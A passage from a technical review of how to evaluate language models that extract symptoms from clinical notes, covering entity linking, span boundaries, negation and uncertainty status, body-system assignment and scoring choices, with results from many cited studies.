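| Llama | 39.4% → 26.1% | 229 → 258 | 34 → 44 | 80 → 43 | 35 → 4 |
| Gemma | 23.9% → 17.1% | 276 → 290 | 28 → 27 | 43 → 28 | 16 → 5 |
| Mistral | 29.5% → 20.9% | 260 → 277 | 38 → 41 | 47 → 26 | 24 → 6 |
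| gpt-oss | 30.5% → 24.6% | 278 → 291 | 39 → 41 | 27 → 11 | 56 → 43 |

Boundary errors rose slightly with linking, from 139 to 153 across the four models, which is unexpected because the paper presents linking as a repair for reworded findings. Missed entities fell from 197 to 108 and spurious ones from 131 to 58. One explanation is that some reworded findings had counted as both missed and spurious, and linking turned each pair of errors into a match, which would be a real improvement.

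But the counts would also fall if the algorithm linked an invented finding to one that the model had missed, which can happen. The algorithm has to link each finding to something, so it linked the invented fever, headache and back pain to "nausea" and "vomiting", the most similar words available. If the model had missed the nausea, the scorer would have counted a correct match instead of a miss and an invention. The published counts do not show how often this happened.

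The effect on a clinician could be worse than the effect on the score. Before linking, anyone who searched the note for "headache" would find nothing and know that something was wrong. Linking adds a highlighted passage to the entry, and if the software displays that passage in place of the model's word, the entry looks fully supported.

Several changes would make linking safer. The program could run the string check first and link only the phrases that fail it. It could then require the linked text to share a main word with the model's phrase, which would allow a link between "skin concerns" and "concerns about her skin" but not between "fever" and "nausea". That rule would also reject "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath", so it needs a list of synonyms. A minimum similarity score is simpler but may not work well, because fever and nausea are both common symptoms and a language model may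 give them fairly similar vectors. Two returned entities that link to the same text are another warning sign, although a harmless split like "muscle pain" and "joint pain" produces the same pattern. Under any rule, the record should keep the model's original word, and evaluators should count inventions before linking.

Linking took about two seconds per note, for ROS sections averaging 65 words. A 65-word section has 2,145 runs of consecutive words, but a 600-word note has 180,300, or 84 times as many. Limiting runs to ten words would reduce the longer note's total to about 6,000.

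### Whether boundary errors matter

Boundary errors are harmless for many uses. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, the task is only to decide whether each feature of the disease is present in a note, and the model returns an excerpt as support. Exact scoring can also penalize a system for boundary choices on which people disagree. When two annotators marked ten of the Japanese progress notes used by Shimizu and colleagues, they agreed exactly on 61 of 87 entities and on 71 if overlaps counted, so they disagreed only about the boundary for 10 entities.

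Boundary mismatches made up a large share of the errors in *CardioLM*, yet the paper reports that clinicians working in seven languages found the output useful, so clinicians may not mind these mismatches much. However, the clinicians' ratings followed the same order as the automatic scores, with symptoms lowest, so the errors that lowered those scores may have bothered the clinicians too.

Boundary errors matter more if someone will use the span itself. A clinician who clicks on "pain" to see the evidence needs to land on the right mention of pain. Boundaries also matter when spans become training data. *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives*, also a study plan, proposes to have an LLM label many notes and then train a smaller model on those labels. It would accept spans that share words with the human annotation, or that a second LLM judges to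 have the same meaning. Spans with inconsistent boundaries could pass both tests, and the smaller model would then learn the inconsistency. Reworded spans have no position in the note, so a tagger can't learn from them until someone finds the original words.

The most harmful boundary errors leave out words that carry medical information. Extracting "chest pain" instead of "severe chest pain" loses the severity, unless the scheme records it in a separate attribute. Extracting "pain" instead of "pain in the left knee" loses the site and probably the body system. Both count as boundary errors, as does the less harmful "fever" for "fevers".

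The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different errors, and it would help to count them separately. The doctor who judged misbounded spans for Nejadgholi and colleagues fully accepted 70% of them. If the same share applied to GPT-4o's 57 boundary errors in the review-of-systems study, about 17 would matter, and they would add 5 points to its span error rate instead of 16.7. That is a rough guess, but an evaluator could check it by sorting the 57 pairs of phrases by hand in under an hour.

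## Checking status: present, absent, uncertain or someone else's

An extracted span can match the note exactly and still have the wrong status. In the constructed output, the model copied "cough" from the note word for word but recorded it as present, although the patient had denied it. While a missed entity leaves a gap in the record, a reversed status replaces a true statement with a false one. The false statement looks well supported because the word "cough" is in the note.

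A wrong status adds little to the usual error rates, because the span is correct and only one of the entity's two labels is wrong. Evaluators therefore need to check status separately.

### The six statuses

The 2010 i2b2/VA contest sorted medical problems into six statuses, and researchers still use its notes to test new systems. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negation Detection*, give an example and a count for each status in the contest's test set:

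| Status | Example | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | "Overnight, the patient became hypoxic" (short of oxygen) | 8,622 | 68.5% |
| Absent | "There was no evidence of diarrhea" | 2,594 | 20.6% |
| Possible | "Small stroke, nearly recovered, likely embolic" (caused by a traveling clot) | 652 | 5.2% |
| Hypothetical | a painkiller to take "p.r.n. pain" (if pain occurs) | 445 | 3.5% |
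| Conditional | "He gets short of breath with one flight of stairs" | 148 | 1.2% |
| Someone else's | "Mother suffer MI in her 50's" (a heart attack) | 131 | 1.0% |

Some of the boundaries between these classes are conventions. The scheme has no class for past conditions, so one the patient once had can count as present. The prompt that Kocaman and colleagues wrote for GPT-4o gives "h/o bilateral DVTs" (a history of blood clots in both legs) as an example of a present condition.

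*A context-blocks model for identifying clinical relationships in patient records* gives the example of a patient who "denied ever having any chest pain, chest pressure, shortness of breath, dyspnea on exertion". The reference labels the first three symptoms as absent but the dyspnea (breathlessness) as conditional, presumably because of the words "on exertion". A model that labelled the dyspnea absent would be scored as wrong, even though it would be right about the patient.

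### Cues, scope and the NegEx rules

A denial in a note usually has a *cue*, such as "no" or "denies", and a *scope*, the text the cue applies to. In "Denies chest pain, cough or dizziness", the scope covers all three symptoms. In "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia", the word "no" applies to the infiltrates (shadows on the lung) but not to the tachycardia (fast heartbeat).

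The cue can also come after the finding, as in "pneumonia was ruled out". Some phrases contain a negative word but deny nothing, such as "gram-negative", which describes a type of bacterium. Some denials have no separate cue. "Afebrile" means the patient has no fever, and "pulse rate 75" means there is no tachycardia.

The classic method for handling all this is NegEx, a short set of rules that Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) described in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*. NegEx needs another program to mark the findings first. It then works through one sentence at a time:

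1. It sets aside phrases that only look like denials, such as "not ruled out".
2. It looks for a cue from its list.
3. It marks a finding as negated if at most five words separate it from a cue. Most cues must come before the finding, but a few can come after it. A marked finding counts as one word, however long it is.

In "Denies chest pain, cough or dizziness", at most three terms ("chest pain", "cough" and "or") separate "Denies" from a symptom, so NegEx gets all three symptoms right. In the longer list "Denies fever, chills, chest pain, cough, wheezing, nausea, vomiting", six findings separate "vomiting" from "Denies", so NegEx would leave vomiting as present. Many ROS lists are even longer.

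Chapman and colleagues tested NegEx on 1,235 findings in 1,000 sentences from intensive care discharge summaries. It identified 77.8% of the findings that physicians had judged absent, and 84.5% of the findings it marked absent were correct. An older program with six cues negated everything from the cue to the end of the sentence. It identified more of the absent findings (88.3%), but only 68.4% of those it marked absent were correct. Three cues, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", accounted for 82% of NegEx's correct negations.

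*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extends the scope of a negation to the end of the sentence unless a word such as "but" ends it sooner. In "She denies headache but complains of dizziness", it negates only the headache. On 90 emergency department reports, it caught 97.0% of the negated conditions, and 97.0% of those it marked as negated were correctly marked. The wider scope does not explain all of the improvement over NegEx, because the program looked for only 55 conditions and an earlier step had already dealt with words like "afebrile".

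Fixed windows are still in use. *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, a 2026 data set of chest X-rays, labels its images with a rule that looks for a cue in the 50 characters before each finding. The rule got 94 of 100 deliberately difficult sentences right. In the other six, the cue was outside that window.

Rules were therefore already good at plain denials in some kinds of notes by 2007. An LLM has no fixed window, so long lists and awkward clauses should cause it fewer errors. Any advantage it has should be in sentences the rules can't parse and in the less common statuses.

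### What overall accuracy hides

Present and absent findings make up 89.1% of the i2b2 test set, so a system could reach that accuracy by labeling them perfectly and calling everything else present. Such a system would record every suspected diagnosis as confirmed and every relative's illness as the patient's own.

The ConText program, which also checks whether a condition belongs to the patient, is a more extreme example. Only 8 of the 1,620 conditions in its test belonged to someone else, and it identified 4 of them. Its accuracy on this question was 99.8%, but labeling every condition as the patient's would have given 99.5%.

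Accuracy also changes with the kind of note. About 48% of the conditions in those emergency department reports were negated, compared with 21% in the i2b2 test set and 11% in *ClinicalBench* (2026), which is based on the MIMIC-IV hospital database. A model that is better at denials than at uncertain findings would score highest on the emergency department reports, even if its accuracy on each class were the same in all three datasets. The low status error rates in the review-of-systems study come from sections that mostly list plain reports and denials, so a narrative assessment full of suspected diagnoses would probably produce more errors.

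### GPT-4o on the i2b2 notes

Kocaman and colleagues compared GPT-4o on the i2b2 test set with several other systems, including a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a BioBERT classifier, both trained on the contest's training notes. The table gives F1 scores. The last row is calculated from the published figures.

| Status | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned Llama | Fine-tuned BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
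| Present | 0.937 | 0.976 | 0.975 |
| Absent | 0.891 | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| Possible | 0.692 | 0.759 | 0.787 |
| Hypothetical | 0.677 | 0.911 | 0.918 |
| Someone else's | 0.805 | 0.943 | 0.913 |
| Average weighted by class size | 0.901 | 0.962 | 0.957 |
| Simple average of the five | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

GPT-4o scores 11 points below the fine-tuned Llama on the simple average and 6 points below it on the weighted average. GPT-4o's biggest shortfall is on hypothetical findings, which are too rare to change the weighted average much.

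The researchers who produced these scores work for John Snow Labs, which sells clinical language software, including models like the ones that beat GPT-4o. They gave the LLMs the correct entities and asked only for the status, so the scores don't include missed or spurious entities, and a full pipeline would do worse.

GPT-4o also read altered text. The contest's data agreement doesn't allow researchers to send the notes to a cloud service, so the company's software first replaced the personal details and medical terms. The swapped terms may have made some sentences odd, and it is hard to know how much this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. The fine-tuned models had also seen thousands of examples of the contest's conventions, while GPT-4o had a one-line definition of each status and a single example. Unfamiliarity with those conventions probably explains some of the gap on hypothetical findings.

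The table omits the conditional class because the two LLMs had no separate score for it. According to the paper, the LLM tests merged it with the hypothetical class. But both LLMs have results for 12,444 entities, which is the full 12,592 minus the 148 conditional ones, so the tests probably left those out.

Agreement among the i2b2 annotators was 0.61 on possible findings and 0.94 on absent ones. GPT-4o's 0.69 on possible findings is about as good as one could expect, given how inconsistent the reference labels are, but its 0.89 on absent findings is a real weakness. NegEx scored slightly higher on absent findings, at 0.897, though this probably overstates its performance because the score covers only the 1,978 of 2,594 absent findings that the program matched.

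If GPT-4o's precision and recall were about equal for each status, its F1 scores imply that it mislabeled around 540 present findings, 280 absent ones, 200 possible ones, 140 hypothetical ones and 25 that belonged to someone else. The last three classes hold 10% of the entities but account for about 30% of the errors. The 280 mislabeled absent findings are about one in nine of all absent findings. F1 doesn't show how many of them GPT-4o labeled present and how many it labeled, say, possible, a difference that matters a lot to someone reading the record.

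Newer models probably do better.

### Possible, probable and definite

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, built a larger test of uncertainty. It has 1,200 texts from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports, with 9,184 pairs of a cue and a finding, such as "possible" and "pneumonia". Each pair has one of five levels. In one experiment, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, 100 pairs from each level and asked it to classify them:

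| Level | Typical cues | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no", "denies" | 94.6 |
| Probable | "likely", "suspicious for" | 72.2 |
| Possible | "may", "cannot exclude" | 67.0 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear", "equivocal" | 83.1 |
| Only something to check | "rule out", "workup for" | 76.1 |

The model had little trouble recognizing denials but often confused adjacent levels of uncertainty. When it classified two to five pairs at once, the scores for probable and possible rose to 82.7 and 76.2, perhaps because it could compare the pairs. Scores for the bottom two levels in the table fell by 3 to 5 points.

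Some of the apparent errors are probably mistakes in the reference labels. Du and colleagues made the labels with rules, because labels from an LLM could share the errors of the LLMs they were testing. Two of them reviewed 891 pairs by hand and judged 82% to be correct. If every incorrect pair also had the wrong level, a perfect model would agree with the reference only about 82% of the time, and Gemini agreed 78.4% of the time. But an incorrect pair may still have the right level, so a perfect model would probably agree more often than that.

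The other experiment tested whether models keep the uncertainty when they rewrite a text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each summarized the texts for another clinician and rewrote them in plain language for patients. The models dropped many findings. Of the findings they kept, they turned 38% to 45% into definite statements, so that "possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia". They made a finding more doubtful only about 2% of the time.

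Telling the models to preserve uncertain statements reduced the share that became definite to 24–29% in the summaries and 34–40% in the patient versions.

These shares may be somewhat too high. More than a third of the benchmark's pairs are denials. If the scoring looked for the listed cues in the new text, a rewording such as "the scan did not show pneumonia" could count as a lost cue even though the meaning was unchanged.

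Extraction with a status field is closer to the classification test, since the model has to choose a status for every finding. A prompt that asks only for "the patient's symptoms and diagnoses" is closer to summarizing, and is more likely to produce a list that omits uncertainty. It also helps to check whether the source text is itself an LLM's summary, since the uncertainty may have been lost before extraction began.

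Rule-based programs tend to make the opposite mistake. The one in *ClinicalBench* had an F1 of 0.970 on absent findings and 0.667 on possible ones. In 11 of its 20 errors, it labeled a finding possible because of a nearby word such as "likely" or "concerning for", but physicians judged the finding present. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, which adapts NegEx, gives "unlikely" as an example of a negation cue, which turns a doubtful finding into an absent one. A scheme with a "possible" class needs a rule for both "likely" and "unlikely".

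### Denials that are hard to read

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* (Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on 151 notes from Japanese primary care clinics. Many of the errors were in lists with a single negative at the end, such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative." This could mean that the patient has neither symptom, or that the patient has diarrhea but no nausea. The researchers say even experts would find it difficult to agree on such cases.

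A rule that looks back five words from "negative" would mark both symptoms as absent, and a rule that looks back one word would mark only the nausea. Neither rule can determine what the doctor meant, nor can a better prompt. It makes sense to ask the clinic how its doctors write such lists or to flag the lists for a person to check.

A few ambiguous lists can decide a comparison between models. On stomach and bowel symptoms, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 scored an F1 of 0.955, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given examples in its prompt but no extra training, scored 0.894. But the test notes had only 22 such symptoms marked as present. The models would get these scores if each missed one symptom, Gemma reported one false symptom and Claude reported four, so the whole gap may come from three false symptoms.

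This kind of ambiguity also occurs in English. The ConText program's errors included "patient does not know if she has a fever", for which neither present nor absent seems right. The three physicians who annotated the Japanese notes also disagreed about fever. Their agreement was at first barely better than chance (a kappa of about 0.02), because they had different rules for patients whose temperature nobody had measured.

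Models can also get the status wrong when a symptom has gone away. Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, compared two fine-tuned Llama models with BioMedICUS, a rule-based program, on notes about COVID-19 and long COVID. One note said "Mild diarrhea today, kaopectate resolved" (Kaopectate is a diarrhea medicine). The annotators marked the diarrhea as present because the patient had it that day, but both LLMs and the rule-based program treated the statement as a denial.

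NegEx had made the reverse mistake. Its list of phrases that only look like denials included "no further", so it marked the bleeding in "no further bleeding" as present, while the physicians called it absent. Both errors come from having to label a symptom that started and stopped as either present or absent. A separate "resolved" status, or an attribute for time, would avoid the problem, but it would also add another label on which annotators could disagree.

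The LLMs did better than BioMedICUS's rules when the difficulty was the scope of a negation. One patient's constipation medicine was "not doing well", and the patient still had "either rabbit turds or diarrhea". BioMedICUS applied "not" to the diarrhea, but the LLMs didn't. Overall, though, the rules performed well. Thakkar and colleagues report that Llama 3, the newer of their two models, was better at detecting denied symptoms, but in their results for the long-COVID notes, BioMedICUS has the higher F1 on denials for 10 of the 14 symptoms.

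Before fine-tuning, the older model, Llama 2, sometimes swapped present and absent. One of its answers listed "Chest Pain (denied)" under positive symptoms and chest pain again under negative ones. The model had evidently detected the denial but listed it in the wrong place. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for symptoms to be "present, absent, or negated" and used "absent" for symptoms the note didn't mention, while many people would use it for symptoms the patient denied. A program can catch some of these errors by looking for findings that appear with two different statuses.

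*Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* reports the worst results on negation. It tested three models on German emergency department notes, with negating words as one type of entity to find. A fine-tuned BERT tagger had an F1 of 0.84 on these words. GLiNER, a general-purpose entity finder, scored 0.35, and a Mistral LLM with 12 billion parameters scored 0.25, finding only 16% of the negating words. The pipeline removes negated symptoms from its output, so each missed negation can leave a denied symptom recorded as present.

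These figures probably reflect the design of the pipeline more than the LLMs' ability to understand German. The test set had only about 22 notes, and the Mistral model was small enough to run on the hospital's own servers. The task was also odd for an LLM, because a model could correctly report that a patient has no chest pain without listing the word "no" as an entity. The more natural test is to ask for each symptom with its status and score the status.

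### Reporting status results

The most informative way to report status is a table of annotated statuses against returned ones, for the entities that the system found. Here is a constructed example with 200 found entities:

| Annotated as | Returned as present | Returned as absent | Returned as possible | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present (110) | 108 | 2 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Absent (80) | 4 | 76 | 0 | 0.96 |
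| Possible (10) | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.46 |

The accuracy is 93.5%, but the table shows that the system reversed six findings (3%) and turned seven of the ten uncertain findings into definite ones. Someone counting coughs would mainly care about the six reversals, while a doctor deciding whether to order a scan might care more about the seven uncertain findings.

Some evaluations treat negation errors and certainty errors alike. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a study of how LLM-written notes affect other LLMs, scores a claim as contradicting the reference if it negates what the reference asserts or states a possibility as a fact. This is reasonable for diagnoses, where a possible pneumonia may call for another test and a definite one for treatment. It is probably too strict for symptom counts. Publishing the full table lets readers apply their own standard.

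Missed entities should be reported separately from status errors. If a system finds 90% of the denied symptoms in a set of notes and gives 97% of those the right status, it returns only 87% of the denied symptoms correctly.

Measuring accuracy on rare statuses takes far more data than most studies have. To estimate the share of findings labeled "possible" that a system gets right to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 96 of them, even if errors are independent. At the i2b2 rate of 5.2%, that means annotating about 1,850 entities, and the same precision for findings that belong to someone else takes about 9,200. The ConText result of 4 out of 8 has a 95% interval from 22% to 78%.

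Evaluators can save work by selecting notes that are likely to contain the rare statuses, such as those with a family history section or words like "possible". The sample then won't have the natural mix of statuses, so they should report results for each status separately and not quote an overall accuracy.

Sampling mentions by the system's own predictions is riskier. *ClinicalBench* chose its 189 test mentions by the status its program had predicted, which is a good way to check how often a predicted "possible" is right. But this method can easily miss uncertain findings that the program wrongly called present, because they would be spread among the thousands of mentions with that label, and the sample included only about 50 of those. The program's perfect recall on possible findings is therefore probably an overestimate.

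## Checking body-system assignment

An evaluator can usually check a finding's status against a specific word in the note, such as "Denies". Often no word in the note identifies the body system, so two doctors could reasonably put the same finding under different headings.

### The 14 headings

The 14 standard headings come from US billing rules. The *1997 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services* (1997) list them with almost no guidance on which symptoms belong under each. Only constitutional (such as fever and weight loss) and integumentary (skin and breast) have a note. The list was meant for counting how many systems a doctor had asked about, so it rarely mattered where any one symptom went.

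Many symptoms fit more than one heading, depending on the cause:

| Symptom | Common choice | Other headings, with a possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dizziness | neurological | ears, nose, mouth and throat (inner ear trouble); cardiovascular (low blood pressure) |
| Leg swelling | cardiovascular | musculoskeletal (a sprain); genitourinary (kidney disease) |
| Fatigue | constitutional | endocrine (an underactive thyroid); psychiatric (depression) |
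| Chest tightness | cardiovascular | respiratory (asthma); musculoskeletal (a strained muscle) |

Some symptoms can fall under more than one body system. The checklist in *CliniChat* (2025), a project on reconstructing clinical interviews, lists shortness of breath under both the respiratory and cardiovascular systems, and headache under both the head and the nervous system. *The Theoretical Construction of a Classification of Clinical Somatic Symptoms* gives vomiting as an example of a symptom that could be digestive or neurological.

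Looking at which symptoms occur together doesn't settle which body system they belong to either. *Somatic Symptoms*, a Danish population study, found that chest pain, rapid heartbeat and respiratory distress formed a single group, while nausea grouped with dizziness, headache and tiredness rather than with stomach pain.

### Choosing the rules

The guidelines for annotators should say whether a finding can have more than one system. The labeling prompt in *R2MED* (2025), a test of medical search, allows only the most relevant system. The one in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) allows several. Both prompts are for labeling whole questions or case reports, but annotators face the same choice for a single symptom. A single label is easy to score, but a model then loses credit for calling chest tightness respiratory when the annotator chose cardiovascular.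 Evaluators can avoid this by letting annotators list every acceptable system and requiring the model to choose one. If the model could also list several, it could get full marks by naming all 14 systems.

In *Extracting Symptoms and their Status from Clinical Conversations* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2019), professional medical scribes labeled conversations between doctors and patients using a list of 186 symptoms, each in one of 14 body systems. If a patient said that exercises hurt, a scribe could validly choose either musculoskeletal pain or constitutional pain, and people and models often confused the two. Three scribes labeled each test conversation. The best model's F1 on symptom names was 0.71 against a vote of the three scribes and 0.81 when it only had to match any one of them. Some of that gain probably comes from symptoms that only one scribe noticed, so ambiguous labels may account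 for less than the full 0.10.

The guidelines should also say whether to follow the note's own headings. In a line such as "Cardiovascular: no chest pain or shortness of breath", the doctor has put shortness of breath under the heart. Following the heading is easy to check and keeps the doctor's arrangement, but the same symptom may then be assigned to different systems in different notes. Using a fixed system for each symptom makes notes comparable, and a lookup table could then replace the LLM for this step. The table would misassign the swelling from a sprained ankle, but it would do so consistently, and someone could correct it in one place.

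The model also needs the information that the rule depends on. Nghiem and colleagues' pipeline assigns body systems in a separate step after extraction, and a model that receives only the list of findings in that step can't follow the note's headings. Some of the annotated entities in that study are names of body systems, which are easy to assign, so error rates on actual symptoms may be higher than the overall 4.8% to 16.9%.

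The pipeline filters out entities whose category is not one of the 14, so a body-system error can also become a missed entity. If a model put toothache under "dental", the toothache would disappear from the output.

### Which systems get confused

A table of annotated systems against returned ones shows where the errors are. Cardamone, Olfson and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unstructured Text in Electronic Health Records for Mental Health Prediction Models*, published much of what such a table would contain. They took 3,707 physical health terms from the records of emergency patients with mental health problems and had GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 OpenAI model, sort them into 19 categories. Its agreement with two clinicians was a kappa of 0.69. These are some of the categories:

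| Clinicians' category | Terms | Model agreed | Most common wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular symptoms | 401 | 88% | other (14), neurological (9), respiratory symptoms (8) |
| Neurological symptoms | 413 | 82% | sensory problems (38), other (8), infectious (5) |
| Gastrointestinal symptoms | 279 | 81% | liver and bile (18), autoimmune (10), infectious (9) |
| Skin and soft tissue | 314 | 78% | infectious (26), other (13), gastrointestinal (9) |
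| Musculoskeletal symptoms | 480 | 67% | other (62), neurological (39), autoimmune (13) |
| Respiratory disorders | 173 | 40% | respiratory symptoms (50), infectious (28), other (10) |

Many of these errors come from the list of categories. It separates respiratory disorders from respiratory symptoms, and merging the two would raise agreement on the disorders from 40% to about 69%. It also mixes body systems with causes, so a skin infection could go under skin or under infectious. The 14 billing headings have fewer such overlaps, but confusion between musculoskeletal and neurological terms would remain, since both groups include complaints such as weakness.

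A model can find nearly all the terms in a category and still put many wrong ones there. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the clinicians on 90% of the 41 terms they had called sensory problems. Its F1 for that category was only 0.35, however, which implies that about four out of five terms it placed there belonged in another category. The clinicians had assigned most of these to the neurological and "other" categories.

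The model also saw each term without the surrounding note and had no definitions of the categories, so it could probably have done better. But an LLM had suggested categories for the physical health terms before the clinicians reviewed them, which may have brought the reference closer to the model's answers.

With 14 systems, there are 182 possible ways to mistake one for another, and most will be rare. It's more useful to sort the errors into defensible ones (shortness of breath as cardiovascular) and plainly wrong ones (nausea as an eye problem) and report both counts.

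### A study of heart and lung findings

Bai and colleagues extracted only heart and lung findings, so a body-system error appears in their study as a spurious or missed finding instead of a wrong label.

The study used 593 MTSamples notes. The 93 notes for developing prompts were all about heart or lung problems and had 168 relevant findings. The 500 test notes covered many areas of medicine and had 1,601 findings, but only about 92 of these, in 69 notes, were cardiorespiratory. A nurse and an informatician with coding experience annotated each note, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75.

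A finding counted as cardiorespiratory if it fit one of the ICD-10-CM codes R00 to R09, which cover the circulatory and respiratory systems together, so the models never had to decide whether chest tightness belonged to the heart or the lungs. The codes also differ from the review of systems. Nosebleeds (R04.0) and throat pain (R07.0) are in the range, although a doctor would normally list both under ears, nose, mouth and throat. Swelling of the feet and ankles is outside the range, so the study counts it as a wrong-system error when a model returns it. *CliniChat*'s checklist lists edema (swelling) as cardiovascular, so the same answer would be correct there.

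Bai and colleagues developed the prompts with Llama 3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. These are the scores on the 93 development notes, where each stage adds to the one before:

| Stage | Findings: precision | Findings: recall | Findings: F1 | Codes: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| List of codes; leave out denied findings | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
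| Only what the note states explicitly | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Separate extraction and coding modules | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Filter for suspicious words | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

With the basic instruction, the model found nearly everything but also returned diagnoses, such as peripheral vascular disease. With the list of codes, it still inferred findings, for example a cough from "congested respirations". The third stage was meant to stop this.

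The largest gain came when the work was split between two modules. In one sample note, the first module returned neck pain and arthritis along with the cough, and the second dropped them because they matched no code on the list. Choosing the body system now meant checking a short list. But this stage also added definitions of "symptom" and "sign" and an instruction to ignore numerical results, so the split may not account for all of the gain.

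The word filter removes entries containing "involving", so it would delete a correct answer if a model wrote out the official description of R09.8 ("other specified symptoms and signs involving the circulatory and respiratory systems"). This could partly explain why OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the second model in the final test, found only 61% of the R09 findings.

### The same output at 0.97 and 0.88

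On the 500 test notes, gpt-oss had an F1 of 0.97 or 0.88 for findings, depending on how Bai and colleagues averaged. The last column gives values calculated for a program that always returns nothing.

| F1 for findings | gpt-oss-120B | Llama 3.3-70B | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all 500 notes | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Average over the 69 notes with findings | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0 |
| All entities pooled | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0 |

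The other 431 notes had nothing to find, so a model got a perfect score on each one if it returned nothing. A program that always returned nothing would therefore score 0.86. The pooled score separates the two models much better. Both missed roughly 12 to 14 of the 92 findings, but Llama returned about 46 spurious ones and gpt-oss about 10.

Llama made at least one error in 48 notes and gpt-oss in 23. Some notes had more than one type:

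| Type of error | Llama (48 notes) | gpt-oss (23 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | 26 | 4 |
| Finding or diagnosis from another system | 10 | 7 |
| Missed finding | 14 | 12 |

The stronger model invented far fewer findings than the weaker one but made almost as many body-system errors. The counts are small, but they suggest that a better model may not fix errors caused by unclear boundaries between body systems.

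The most common error was inferring high or low blood pressure from the numbers alone. A nurse would do the same with a reading of 187/105, so some of these errors are arguably differences in convention.

Scores for single codes are less reliable. Llama's F1 for R01 (heart murmurs and other heart sounds) was 0.40, but both models' published precision and recall are consistent with a test set containing only two such findings.

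### Wrong codes that counted as right

The scoring compared only the first three characters of each code so that R01 and R01.1 would match, but this also let through real errors. In the sample note, Llama coded premature heartbeats as R00.1 (slow heartbeat) instead of R00.8 (other abnormalities of the heartbeat). The answer counted as correct because both codes begin with R00. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

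The rule would accept worse errors than this one. R00 covers both fast and slow heartbeats, and R03 covers both high and low blood pressure readings, so a model could report the opposite of the documented finding and still be marked correct. A better rule would accept two codes as a match only if they are identical or one is a less specific version of the other. R01 would still match R01.1, but R00.1 would no longer match R00.8.

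### GPT-4o on urological and cardiorespiratory notes

An earlier study from the same research group tested whether findings from some systems are harder to extract. Reategui-Rivera and Finkelstein, in *Evaluation of the Performance of a Large Language Model to Extract Signs* (2025), had GPT-4o list all signs and symptoms in 27 urological and 97 cardiorespiratory MTSamples notes. They scored the full lists, and separately scored only the findings from each note's specialty. Subtracting the specialty results from the full results gives the rows for other findings.

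| Notes | Findings | Annotated | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urological | All | 138 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| | Urological | 53 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| | Other | 85 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Cardiorespiratory | All | 622 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| | Cardiorespiratory | 276 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| | Other | 346 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

GPT-4o missed 38% of the heart and lung findings and 21% of the other findings in the same notes. Reategui-Rivera and Finkelstein suggest that it overlooked rarer or subtler terms.

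The precision figures are probably too low, because a single person annotated the notes and every disagreement counted as the model's error. The study also does not measure body-system assignment, since the model only had to list findings. It shows that recall can vary by body system, however, so an evaluator who reports only a pooled score could miss a weakness in the one system a clinic cares about.

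### When a wrong system matters

Billing used to be the obvious reason to check body-system assignment. The 1997 guidelines graded a review of systems by whether it covered only the system related to the problem, two to nine systems, or at least ten. A wrong assignment therefore mattered only if it moved the count across one of these limits. If a model put the cough in the constructed text under constitutional, the count would fall from five systems to four, which is still in the two-to-nine category.

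According to CGS Medicare (2024), a company that processes Medicare claims, these counts stopped mattering for office visits in January 2021 and for most other visits in January 2023. The errors could still affect an audit or a study of older visits.

Filters are a more current concern. If a cardiologist's screen shows only cardiovascular findings, it omits leg swelling filed under musculoskeletal, even though the finding was extracted correctly. The finding also clutters another specialist's list.

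Some extraction systems record only whether the patient has any symptom in each body system, the prediction target in *Extracting Structured Data from Physician-Patient Conversations By Predicting Noteworthy Utterances* (2020). One wrong assignment can then cause two errors. If the joint pain in the constructed text goes under neurological, the musculoskeletal answer changes from yes to no and the neurological answer from no to yes. Another symptom in either system can keep that system's answer correct, so a wrong assignment matters most when a patient has few symptoms.

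An alert for "chest pain" works whichever body system the model assigns, but an alert for "any new cardiovascular symptom" can fail if the model files chest tightness under respiratory. Triggering alerts on named symptoms is therefore safer.

Assigning a symptom to the wrong body system does little harm when people see the symptom itself. A doctor reading a complete list will recognize dizziness under any heading, and a surveillance team counting coughs can ignore the headings. In these cases, body-system errors raise the label error rate without making the output much less useful, so evaluators should report them separately from status errors.

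## Testing on other hospitals' notes and with other models

The error rates in the review-of-systems study come from sample reports on one public website. A hospital that ran the same pipeline on its own notes could get quite different rates.

### Why error rates change from place to place

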